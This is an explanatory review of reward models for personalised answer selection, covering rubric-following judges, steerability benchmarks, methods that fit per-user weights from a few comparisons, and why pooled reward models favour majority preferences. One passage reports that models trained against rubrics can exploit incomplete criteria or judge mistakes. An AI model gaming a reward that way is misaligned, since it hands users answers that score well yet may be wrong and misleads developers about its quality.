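R3 is a family of generative reward models that accept any written rubric. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, define its job as a function with four inputs and two outputs:

f(task instruction, input, response or responses, rubric) = (explanation, score)

Given a rubric and one or two responses, R3 writes its reasoning and then gives a score. For a single response, the score is either a whole number from 1 to 5 or true/false. For a pair, it is the name of the better response. A user who wants a correct, brief, moderately simple answer about tides might write a rubric in which 5 means correct, under 100 words and free of unexplained terms, 3 means correct but long or technical, and 1 means wrong. For a different user, only the rubric has to change.

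Anugraha and colleagues built the training data in stages:

1. They collected more than 4 million examples from 45 public sources, covering chat, mathematics, code and fact-checking.
2. They grouped the examples by topic and sampled 20,000 that differed from one another.
3. They gave each example a rubric. Where a dataset had none, GPT-4.1 mini wrote one for tasks that score a single response from 1 to 5, and templates supplied the rubrics for pairs and true-or-false tasks.
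4. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning, a score and a short justification for every example.
5. They discarded examples where that score differed from the known label, which left about 14,000.
6. For a smaller set, they also removed examples that a 4-billion-parameter model got right five times out of five, which left about 4,000.

They then fine-tuned open language models to reproduce the reasoning and scores. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B chose the better response in 84.0% of cases on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs with subtle errors and distracting differences in style. The unmodified model scored 81.5%. In a training setup that used less compute, accuracy was 83.5% with the full data, 76.3% without rubrics and 71.2% without the reasoning.

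This is good evidence that rubrics and written reasoning make judgements more accurate, but weaker evidence of steerability. RM-Bench and RewardBench don't measure steerability because each pair of responses has one right answer. FeedbackBench comes closer because models must score responses under rubrics written for particular tasks. On FeedbackBench, R3's rank agreement with the reference scores was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Most of R3's ability to apply a rubric was therefore present in the language model before the extra training.

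When R3 scores 16 candidates from 1 to 5 for best-of-n, at least four must share a score, so ties for first place will be common. Comparing candidates in pairs avoids ties but takes 15 judgements for a knockout tournament and 120 for every possible pair, each with its own written reasoning. Anugraha and colleagues cite evidence that reversing the order of two responses can flip a language model's verdict. RewardAnything avoids separate pairwise judgements by scoring and ranking the whole group in one output. Its training penalises ranking two responses in the wrong order more heavily when their true scores are far apart, so the model learns to avoid large mistakes first.

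### Who writes the rubric

A reward model that uses a rubric may write its own instead of using the reader's, as RM-R1 does. RM-R1 is prompted to classify each question as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and then checks both responses against its solution. For a chat question, it writes criteria suited to the question, gives each a weight, justifies them, and then compares the responses.

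Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 first on reasoning written by stronger models and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the recorded preference and −1 when it didn't. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model they tested. But the reward trains the model to find criteria that reproduce the annotators' choices, and a user with different tastes gets the same criteria as everyone else. Researchers disagree on whether a user could override them. Anugraha and colleagues list RM-R1's rubrics as customisable, while Wang, Zeng and colleagues write that users can't supply their own principles. A user can edit the prompt, but RM-R1's training never rewarded following an outside rubric.

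People leave things out when they write their own rubrics. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that language models trained against rubrics can exploit incomplete criteria or mistakes by the judge, which is another form of over-optimisation. With best-of-n, if a rubric scores answers on brevity and plain words but not correctness, a large batch makes it more likely that the top-scoring answer is wrong, even though it is short and plainly worded.

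### Training a model to reason from a stated perspective

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, but a perspective, such as "the right to life and wellbeing", requires the judge to work out what follows from it in each case. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested whether training can improve this step. They gave a model a question, a perspective and a fixed set of answers, and had it choose the answer that best fits the perspective.

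The experiments used two datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model decides whether a moral perspective supports an action, such as stealing food to feed orphans, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, it predicts the most common answer to a survey question among a group of Americans. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
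| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, no training | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Training to answer directly | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Training on human-written reasoning | 78.7% | not tested |
| Training on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 72.3% |

In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It outscored GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that received only a prompt and reached 76.5% and 66.3%. It also needed only 10–20% of the training examples to match the other trained models on Value Kaleidoscope, and 25–30% on OpinionQA. Learning to imitate another model's reasoning worked slightly worse than learning the answers without reasoning, so the gain came from rewarding reasoning that led to the right choice rather than from reasoning text alone.

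Reinforcement learning led to better choices but less readable explanations. Zhang and colleagues gave each piece of reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without naming the perspective. Claude could infer the model's answer in 77% of the Value Kaleidoscope cases and 70% of the OpinionQA cases after reinforcement learning, compared with 90% and 95% after training on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning. The researchers read 20 of the failures and found that the reasoning weighed several viewpoints before reaching an answer, which can hide the final stance. Such reasoning would give limited help to a user who wants to know why a selector chose a response.

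The method also needs labelled examples of the same kind as the questions it will be used on. All the answers in these tests were short fixed options. Choosing among 16 full-length responses is harder because they differ in many ways unrelated to the perspective.

### Full profiles and relevant lines

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives a judge a user's profile and two full-length responses that differ in several ways at once. It measures how often the judge picks the response that fits the profile. The judges tested were four general language models and two scalar reward models.

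Each profile combines values and style. For values, the researchers took 18 varied sets of answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about topics such as religion, family and politics, and rewrote them as statements. For style, each user prefers one of two options for each of four attributes: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. That gives 16 style combinations and 18 × 16 = 288 profiles.

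GPT-4o wrote two responses to each of 24 questions, one for each side of a survey statement, and then rewrote them in different styles. The verbose versions averaged 218 words and the concise ones 49. With four style attributes and six kinds of pair for each question, the total is

288 profiles × 24 questions × 4 attributes × 6 kinds of pair = 165,888 pairs

This number overstates the independent evidence, because every profile uses the same 24 questions. The style levels are also far apart, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can find a response of medium length.

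Given the full profile of about 200 value statements and 4 style statements, the best model chose the correct response about 75% of the time. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was over 99%. Ghate and colleagues conclude that judges struggle to identify which parts of a profile matter.

The benchmark's construction explains some of that gap. The researchers kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when it saw just the relevant lines. This guarantees GPT-4.1 a score near 100% with those lines alone, and similar models probably score high too. The filter is useful because it removes pairs with no clear answer, and human reviewers who checked part of the data judged 98.6% of samples valid. But real candidates aren't filtered this way, so the 99% figure doesn't estimate how well a short description would work in practice. The 75% figure measures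 how often the judge chooses correctly with a long profile when a correct choice is known to be possible.

A request like "correct, brief, moderately simple" contains no irrelevant lines. Irrelevant lines are mainly a problem for systems that store a long description of each user and insert all of it every time. With such descriptions, written reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 2 to 4 for Qwen-2.5-7B when the profile included values, but didn't help Llama-3.1-8B or Gemini-2.5-Flash. Ghate and colleagues had switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning and capped its output at 800 tokens, which may explain its result. Stronger reasoning models released since then may pick out the relevant lines more reliably.

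### Defaults that the profile has to outweigh

Ghate and colleagues also ran the judges with no profile, which shows the default preferences, g in the formula above. All six leaned towards secular answers, such as those that give God little importance. They tended to prefer responses that were verbose, cold and hard to read, though Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred concise ones. Most also leaned towards confident responses, GPT-4.1-Mini especially. A religious user who wants short, warm, tentative answers therefore disagrees with the defaults on nearly every attribute, while a user who shares the defaults may get a suitable response even from a judge that ignores the profile.

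In some pairs, one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only their style. When the prompt didn't specify a priority, the judges chose the style match about two thirds of the time, an average lead of 33 points over the values match. The gap reached 47 points for one of the scalar models. A similar bias remained when the researchers gave four statements of each kind, so the gap wasn't simply due to the style statements being fewer and easier to find.

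Choosing style in this situation isn't clearly a mistake, since the user never said that values came first. EVALUESTEER still counts the value match as correct, which lowers accuracy scores when no priority is given. Judges did better when the prompt named the priority. A target profile should therefore name it too, for example by stating that correctness matters more than brevity.

### Can a benchmark isolate personal taste?

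EVALUESTEER's users are synthetic combinations of survey answers and style settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) instead starts from questions that real people asked. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that records each person's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for that person should cover. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers in three areas: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers to each question, one to cover the person's points and the other to avoid them.

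Gemini-3-Flash had the best result, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It scored 72.36% on arts, 75.51% on society and 74.8% over all the pairs. When the researchers gave it the person's list of points, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. As in EVALUESTEER, that ceiling partly reflects how the data was made, because the same model had written the answers to follow or avoid those points.

Ma and colleagues measured the headline scores without giving the models any user profile. They reasoned that standard reward models never learned to use one, so leaving it out treats all models alike. Because no model had any information about the user, the scores can't show how well a model would use such information. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap of more than 20 points as a failure to infer and apply personal criteria.

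What needs explaining, then, is why the scores are so far above 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and general good practice. One user's list, for example, included communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider good advice. Another possible reason is that the rejected answers were somewhat worse in general. Five annotators shared the task of rating all the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the range of averages across the three areas:

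| Rating | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the person's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The difference in personal fit is by far the largest, but the rejected answers also score lower on everything else, by up to 0.67 points for helpfulness. A reward model that only detects general quality could therefore beat chance. The annotators knew the person's points when they rated the answers, so a halo effect may have lowered the rejected answers' other ratings and made the difference in quality look larger than it is.

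Ma and colleagues checked for differences in style. Simple classifiers that used only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, identified the chosen answer with 61% to 65% accuracy. They take this as a sign that style doesn't reveal the chosen answer, but that accuracy is well above chance and not far below that of several reward models. Their paraphrasing test is more convincing. After a language model reworded every answer, the accuracy of six scalar models changed by no more than 2.1 points, so those models were not relying heavily on exact wording.

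### Benchmark accuracy and best-of-n results

Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to test whether a model that does well on these pairs also picks better answers from a batch. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question, each reward model chose one, and a 32-billion-parameter judge scored the chosen answer from 0 to 1 against the person's points. A single answer without selection averaged 0.136.

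| Reward model | Average accuracy on pairs | Rank | Best-of-16 score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | 68.5% | 2 | 0.187 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2, 1 billion | 66.9% | 3 | 0.190 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2, 3 billion | 66.8% | 4 | 0.190 | 4 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 5 | 0.179 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 6 | 0.219 | 2 |

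Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For six models it is 1 − D/35, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 26, so the correlation is 0.26. If one ranking were random, the two would agree at least this well about a third of the time. The model that did worst on the pairs, scoring barely above chance, came second at choosing from the batch.

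Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor of downstream performance. It did better than two earlier personalised benchmarks, which both had a correlation of 0.09. It did much better on measures that weight the top of the list more heavily, where both rankings put the same model first. They also report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these reflect the large number of pairs and don't make up for having only six models. On this evidence, a developer who wants a reward model for personalised best-of-n should test it on best-of-n directly.

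### Turning a history into criteria

When Ma and colleagues did supply the profile, they used up to ten of the person's earlier questions, chosen for their relevance to the current one. Adding this raw history to the input made the reward models less accurate. A past question about moving abroad doesn't state what the person wants from an answer about a difficult manager, and the models had never learned to infer it.

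The researchers then trained a planner, a language model that reads the current question and the history and lists the points the answer should probably cover. Its training data came from LaMP-QA's training examples, which include the correct lists. When the reward models received these predicted points instead of the raw history, they recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile. As in EVALUESTEER, the judge worked better with a few relevant criteria than with a long record. But the planner may also have learned which points most people want covered for a given type of question. Comparing it with a planner that reads only the question would show how much of the improvement came from the person's history.

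Another approach is to train the reward model itself to use information about the person. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Bradley-Terry model and models based on four methods for learning individual preferences (GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe). They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different language models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three areas.

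| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, with profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the profile improved scores for 12 of the 15 combinations of method and subject area. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it improved only 5, and PAL lost about 6 points on average. A Bradley-Terry model with no profile had the best score in the table. The paper is inconsistent about what "no profile" means for that model, because one passage describes the profile as withheld and another describes the model as still receiving some user context.

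These scores are a poor guide to how well the four personalised methods work in their intended setting. Several of them normally learn from many choices by the same person, but this benchmark has only one question per person. Ma and colleagues therefore had to replace those choices with a written summary or a few past posts, which show a person's interests but not which of two answers they would prefer.

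## Estimating a person's target from their own choices

Many people can't describe the answer they want but can say which of two answers they prefer. A system can use those choices to estimate a person's target without asking them to write a profile. The main difficulty is that each person provides little evidence. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* reports that this is often only 5 to 15 comparisons, and a comparison doesn't include the reason for the choice.

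Ten comparisons are too few to train a whole reward model, so the usual solution is to train most of the model on data from many people and fit only a small part to each person's own choices.

### LoRe: shared functions and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the simplest version of this idea. Their method, low-rank reward modelling, learns K reward functions, R₁ to R_K, that everyone shares. Each person has K weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The person's score for a response y to a prompt x is

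score = w₁·R₁(x, y) + … + w_K·R_K(x, y)

This is a weighted sum like the ones described earlier, except that nobody chooses the attributes. Training finds the functions that best explain how people's choices differ, and those functions may not match any named attribute.

In the experiments, an existing reward model turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and each shared function is a linear combination of those numbers. Training adjusts the functions and all the participants' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new person, training keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's K weights, using the same loss. Best-of-n can then use the personal score to select responses.

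The training data has to record who made each choice and include more than one choice per person. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, if half of all choices favour the more detailed answer, people might be indifferent or firmly divided, and one choice per person isn't enough to tell which. Two similar choices per person are enough, because indifferent people contradict themselves half the time and people with firm preferences never do.

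### Fitting two weights from three comparisons

Suppose there are two shared functions, one that rewards detail and one that rewards brevity. A new person has weight w on detail and 1 − w on brevity, and makes three choices. The table shows how far the chosen answer scored above the rejected one.

| Comparison | Gap in detail | Gap in brevity | Gap in the person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |
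| 2 | +1 | −2 | 3w − 2 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3w |

The person chose the more detailed answer twice and the briefer one once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of all three choices is

L(w) = σ(3w − 1) · σ(3w − 2) · σ(2 − 3w)

| w | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(w) | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.146 | 0.193 | 0.173 |

The choices are most probable at w = 0.80, so LoRe would give detail four times as much weight as brevity. But the same choices would be about three quarters as probable with equal weights. If every value of w was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 90% chance that w lies between 0.16 and 0.96, and a 31% chance that it is below 0.5.

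Because of this uncertainty, the fitted weights may select the wrong response. Suppose one candidate scores 1 point higher on detail and another scores 1 point higher on brevity. The fitted weights select the detailed candidate, but there is a 31% chance that the person's true weights favour the brief one. Thirty comparisons in the same proportions would narrow the 90% range to about 0.58 to 0.96.

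A single choice can also change the estimate a lot. If the person had picked the other answer in comparison 3, all three gaps would increase with w, and the best fit would be w = 1, with no weight on brevity. If the weights didn't have to add up to 1, they could grow without limit whenever some set of weights explained every choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits unrestricted weights and avoids this by penalising large ones.

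Some comparisons provide no information about the weights. If one answer scores 1 point higher on both functions, the gap in the person's score is 1 for every w, so the choice can't help estimate w.

### PAL: a personal point in a learned space

*PAL* uses the ideal-point model from psychology, which assumes that each person has an ideal point in some space and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. This resembles the distance rule, but the target comes from the person's choices. Everyone shares a function f, which maps responses into the space, and K prototype points, p₁ to p_K. Each person has weights that can't be negative and add up to 1, and their ideal point is

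a = w₁·p₁ + … + w_K·p_K

The score is −‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖², so responses closer to the ideal point score higher. For a new person, PAL fits only the weights. Before that person has made any choices, PAL can use the average ideal point of the people in its training data.

PAL is more similar to LoRe than it looks. If f leaves its input unchanged, and y stands for the response's position in the space, then

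w₁·‖y − p₁‖² + … + w_K·‖y − p_K‖² = ‖y − a‖² + a constant

Because the constant is the same for every response, ranking responses by distance to the personal point gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted sum of shared functions, each measuring closeness to one prototype. With equally weighted prototypes at verbosity 0.1 and 0.9, the score peaks at 0.5.

LoRe's functions, unlike a weighted sum of ordinary attribute scores, could also produce such a peak, but only if the 4,096 numbers already contain the information in a suitable form.

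A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so it can represent a person who wants long answers about physics and short ones about cooking. It measures the angle between the response and the ideal point instead of the distance. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

### VPL: a hidden variable inferred from choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents VPL, a method that trains two neural networks shared by everyone instead of fitting weights for each new person. An encoder takes a person's past choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that represents the person's preferences. A reward network takes a response y and a value of z and outputs a score, r(y, z).

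Training uses some of a person's choices to infer z and checks how well the reward network predicts another choice by the same person. It maximises

average log-probability of the choice − divergence from the prior

The prior is a fixed distribution over z that the model starts from before it has any choices. The divergence term keeps the encoder's output close to the prior unless moving away improves predictions. For a new person, one pass through the encoder estimates z without further training.

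Because the encoder outputs a distribution, it can also help choose which comparisons to show a new person. Poddar and colleagues picked those expected to provide the most information about z. In simulated robot tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many comparisons. They suggest the approach could also work for language models.

Their 2024 language experiments used GPT-2 and Llama 2, with users constructed from UltraFeedback's attribute scores, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In one dataset, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. The model inferred each user's z from 2 to 8 of their choices.

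| Users and language model | Pooled reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two users, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The pooled reward model was trained on all users' choices, with no information about who made each one. It had little chance of doing well with two users, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which both users agreed. The results are good evidence that VPL can distinguish a few sharply different types of user, but real people's preferences overlap and vary more. VPL still outperformed the pooled model when the researchers reversed 25% of the choices used to infer z. At 50%, the choices carried no information and the advantage disappeared.

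### SynthesizeMe: a persona written from past choices

SynthesizeMe uses text instead of weights or hidden numbers. A language model writes a description of the person, called a persona, in three steps:

1. The language model guesses which answer the person chose in each past comparison and explains its guess. The method keeps the explanations behind correct guesses. It tries this on 10 random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices set aside for checking.
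2. The language model turns those explanations into a persona.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model guesses again. Ten more trials find which past choices work best as examples.

An ordinary language model then judges new responses with the persona and examples in its prompt. The researchers optimised the instructions for writing personas on one group of people and reused those instructions for everyone else. Unlike a list of weights, a persona is readable to the person it describes. However, someone with seven comparisons can spare only a few for checking, so the best result from ten trials may be due to chance.

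The researchers tested the method on real people from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people around the world. They kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly, which makes high accuracy unlikely. These are the results for Llama with 70 billion parameters:

| Personal information in the prompt | Chatbot Arena (median of 7 comparisons per person) | PRISM (median of 22) |
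|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

With this model, the examples produced all of the improvement. The persona was more useful with the 8-billion-parameter model. When that model used persona-writing instructions optimised with the larger model, the persona raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%, and adding examples raised accuracy to 61.6%. The margins of error there are about 4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

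The researchers also retested VPL and PAL on the same pairs, and no method was best in every comparison. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SynthesizeMe scored highest on Chatbot Arena, at 61.6%, compared with 56.7% for PAL and 54.9% for VPL. On PRISM, VPL scored highest, at 58.2%, compared with 55.2% for SynthesizeMe and 54.2% for PAL.

### LoRe's results for new people

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with VPL, PAL and a pooled reward model on users who were not in the training data. Their datasets included Reddit TLDR, which contains annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and PersonalLLM, which supplies responses and scores for simulated users.

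| Dataset | Comparisons per new person | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, real people | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit TLDR, real people | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |

The PRISM result is the most impressive and the most surprising, given how little three comparisons revealed in the worked example. Wide uncertainty about a person's weights does less harm when most plausible weights rank the candidates in the same order. The gain probably comes from the personal weights, because with the same weights for everyone, LoRe's score would be a linear function of the 4,096 numbers, as the pooled model already is. Accuracy also rose as LoRe received more comparisons from each person.

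PAL scored 70.8% on people in its training data, almost the same as LoRe, but only 59.0% on new people. Bose and colleagues, who developed LoRe, also found that the hidden representations in PAL and VPL hardly changed as new people made more choices. They ran these comparisons themselves, so an independent test of all three methods would be stronger evidence. The SynthesizeMe benchmark didn't include LoRe, and Personalized RewardBench tested PAL, VPL and SynthesizeMe in 2026 using text profiles instead of people's choices.

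On Reddit TLDR, LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.2 points when each of the 20 training participants had provided 100 comparisons. With 150 comparisons each, the lead fell to 2.4 points, mostly because the pooled model improved.

The simulated users choose according to a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. LoRe assumes this same form, so its high accuracy mainly shows that the fitting works when that assumption is true.

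### Simulated moral preferences

Freedman's method also uses shared functions and personal weights, but uses them to make decisions for a group. A "jury" of personal reward models ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule combines the rankings. To keep up with changing values, developers can fit weights for new participants without changing the shared functions.

In a small experiment from May 2026, Freedman set the shared functions by hand instead of learning them. The functions represented six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Claude Opus 5 rated every response on each foundation from −2 to 2.

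The simulated annotators were meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and their weights were drawn from distributions that Freedman specified. For example, most of the 16th-century annotators gave high weights to authority and purity and a negative weight to equality. Each annotator made 20 choices, with some randomness, and the method estimated six weights from those choices.

Freedman then tested the estimated weights on new questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The estimated and true weights ordered 91% of response pairs the same way for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. This suggests that 20 comparisons can be enough for a useful estimate of six weights. Freedman also cites a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights.

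The voting rule mattered more when the jury mixed centuries. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four voting rules in 7 of 9 cases, while juries drawn from all three centuries did so in 1 of 3. But the simulated annotators chose according to the same six ratings that the method used to estimate their weights, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when someone cares about something the shared functions don't measure.

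### Preferences outside the shared functions

A weighted sum can only represent preferences that are combinations of the shared functions. Suppose the functions measure only detail and formality, and a reader wants humour. A funny answer and a dull one that are equally detailed and formal will get the same score, whatever the weights. Collecting more comparisons won't help, because no weight corresponds to humour.

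LoRe also bans negative weights, so if every shared function scores answer X above answer Y, every person's score must too, and LoRe can't represent someone who reliably prefers Y. Freedman allows negative weights, which can represent a person who dislikes what a function rewards, but not a preference that no function measures.

A simple model shows how much accuracy this can cost. Suppose a person always chooses the answer with the higher true score, and the gap between two answers is the sum of a part inside the span and a part outside it. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and s is the share of the gap's variance that lies outside the span, the highest possible accuracy is

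1/2 + arcsin(√(1 − s)) / π

| Share of variance outside the span | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% |

More comparisons can bring the fitted weights closer to this limit but can't raise it.

PAL has a similar limit, since a mixture of prototypes at verbosity 0.1 and 0.9 can't produce an ideal point of 1.0. VPL isn't restricted to weighted sums, but z can only select among the scoring patterns that the reward network learned during training. SynthesizeMe has no fixed set of functions, so a persona can mention humour if the language model identifies it in the person's choices, but the judge then has to apply that description correctly.

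Relying on fixed features can also cause errors when everyone agrees. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that one linear reward fitted to many people's choices sometimes ranks two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. This happens because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit can get a unanimous comparison wrong.

Adding more shared functions lets LoRe represent more kinds of preference, but it must then fit more weights from the same few comparisons. LoRe can learn a function for humour only if the people in its training data differ in how much humour they want and their choices show this difference.

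## Why reward models favour the preferences most common in their training data

The methods in the previous section need a record of who made each choice. Developers more often train a pooled reward model, which has no such record. Its predictions can be accurate for the group as a whole, but using them for best-of-n selection can give every reader the answer that only the majority wanted.

### How a 70/30 split becomes 100/0

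Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a long answer about tides and 30% prefer a short one. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, show that the Bradley-Terry loss for a single pair is lowest when the score gap is

gap = ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the share of people who choose the long answer. With q = 0.7 the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and σ(0.85) gives back the 70%. So far the reward model has kept the split intact.

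Best-of-n selection removes the minority's preference for short answers because it returns the highest-scoring candidate, however small the margin. Suppose half of the base model's answers are long, all long answers share one score, and all short answers share a lower one. The reader then gets a short answer only if every candidate is short, which happens 6% of the time at n = 4 and 0.002% at n = 16.

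Training a language model on the score has a similar effect. Raheja and Pochhi describe the extreme case, preference collapse, in which training with no penalty for moving away from the base model puts all the probability on the top-scored response. A penalty weakens this effect but does not remove it. The tilted distribution from the discussion of soft best-of-n multiplies each base-model probability by exp(r/λ). If the base model writes long and short answers equally often, long answers make up 70% of the tilted distribution at λ = 1, 93% at λ = 1/3 and 99% at λ = 0.2.

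When choosing between these two candidates, soft best-of-n at λ = 1 would return the long answer 70% of the time, which matches the split among annotators. But a random reader would get the answer they prefer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, compared with 70% if everyone gets the long answer. Randomising gives the minority their preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never, but the larger group who prefer the long answer get it 70% of the time instead of always. Doing better than 70% overall requires information about who is asking.

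Some developers discard disagreement among annotators before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many deployments take a majority vote and train only on the winning choice, so a 51/49 split looks the same as a unanimous choice in the training data.

### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Pooling also loses information about how much each answer matters to people. Suppose 70% of people value the long answer 1 unit more than the short one, and 30% value it 5 units less. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so on average people are better off with the short answer. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own values, the share of choices that favour the long answer is

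0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 51.4%

The pooled reward model therefore scores the long answer slightly higher, and best-of-n returns it.

This happens because a person can contribute at most one vote to a comparison. Once someone is nearly certain to choose the short answer, a stronger dislike of the long one hardly changes the data:

| Minority's loss from the long answer | Average difference | Choices favouring the long answer |
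|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 59.2% |
| 2 | +0.1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | −0.8 | 51.4% |
| 50 | −14.3 | 51.2% |

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more concrete example. A company builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Perhaps 80% of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score responses with this information lower. This saves most customers a small inconvenience, but low-income customers may never learn how they could afford college.

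Limiting everyone to one vote also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that pooling people's preferences ranks responses by their average value when the variation between people has the same distribution for every response and is independent from one response to the next. Random disagreement can meet these conditions, but disagreement about length doesn't, because the same people dislike one long answer after another.

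### The link to Borda counting

With more than two responses, the pooled score corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count if it has unlimited data and can give every response its own score.

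During training, each choice raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's. These adjustments balance only when every response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. All the responses to a prompt face the same pool of opponents, so a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate. When the adjustments balance, the scores must therefore rank the responses by their actual win rates.

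This rule doesn't always pick the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins when everyone chooses consistently:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people like A best, but B has the highest Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability, which favours compromises and can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. "The preferences most common in the training data" therefore means the majority's choice when there are two answers, but can mean an answer that few people would pick first when there are more.

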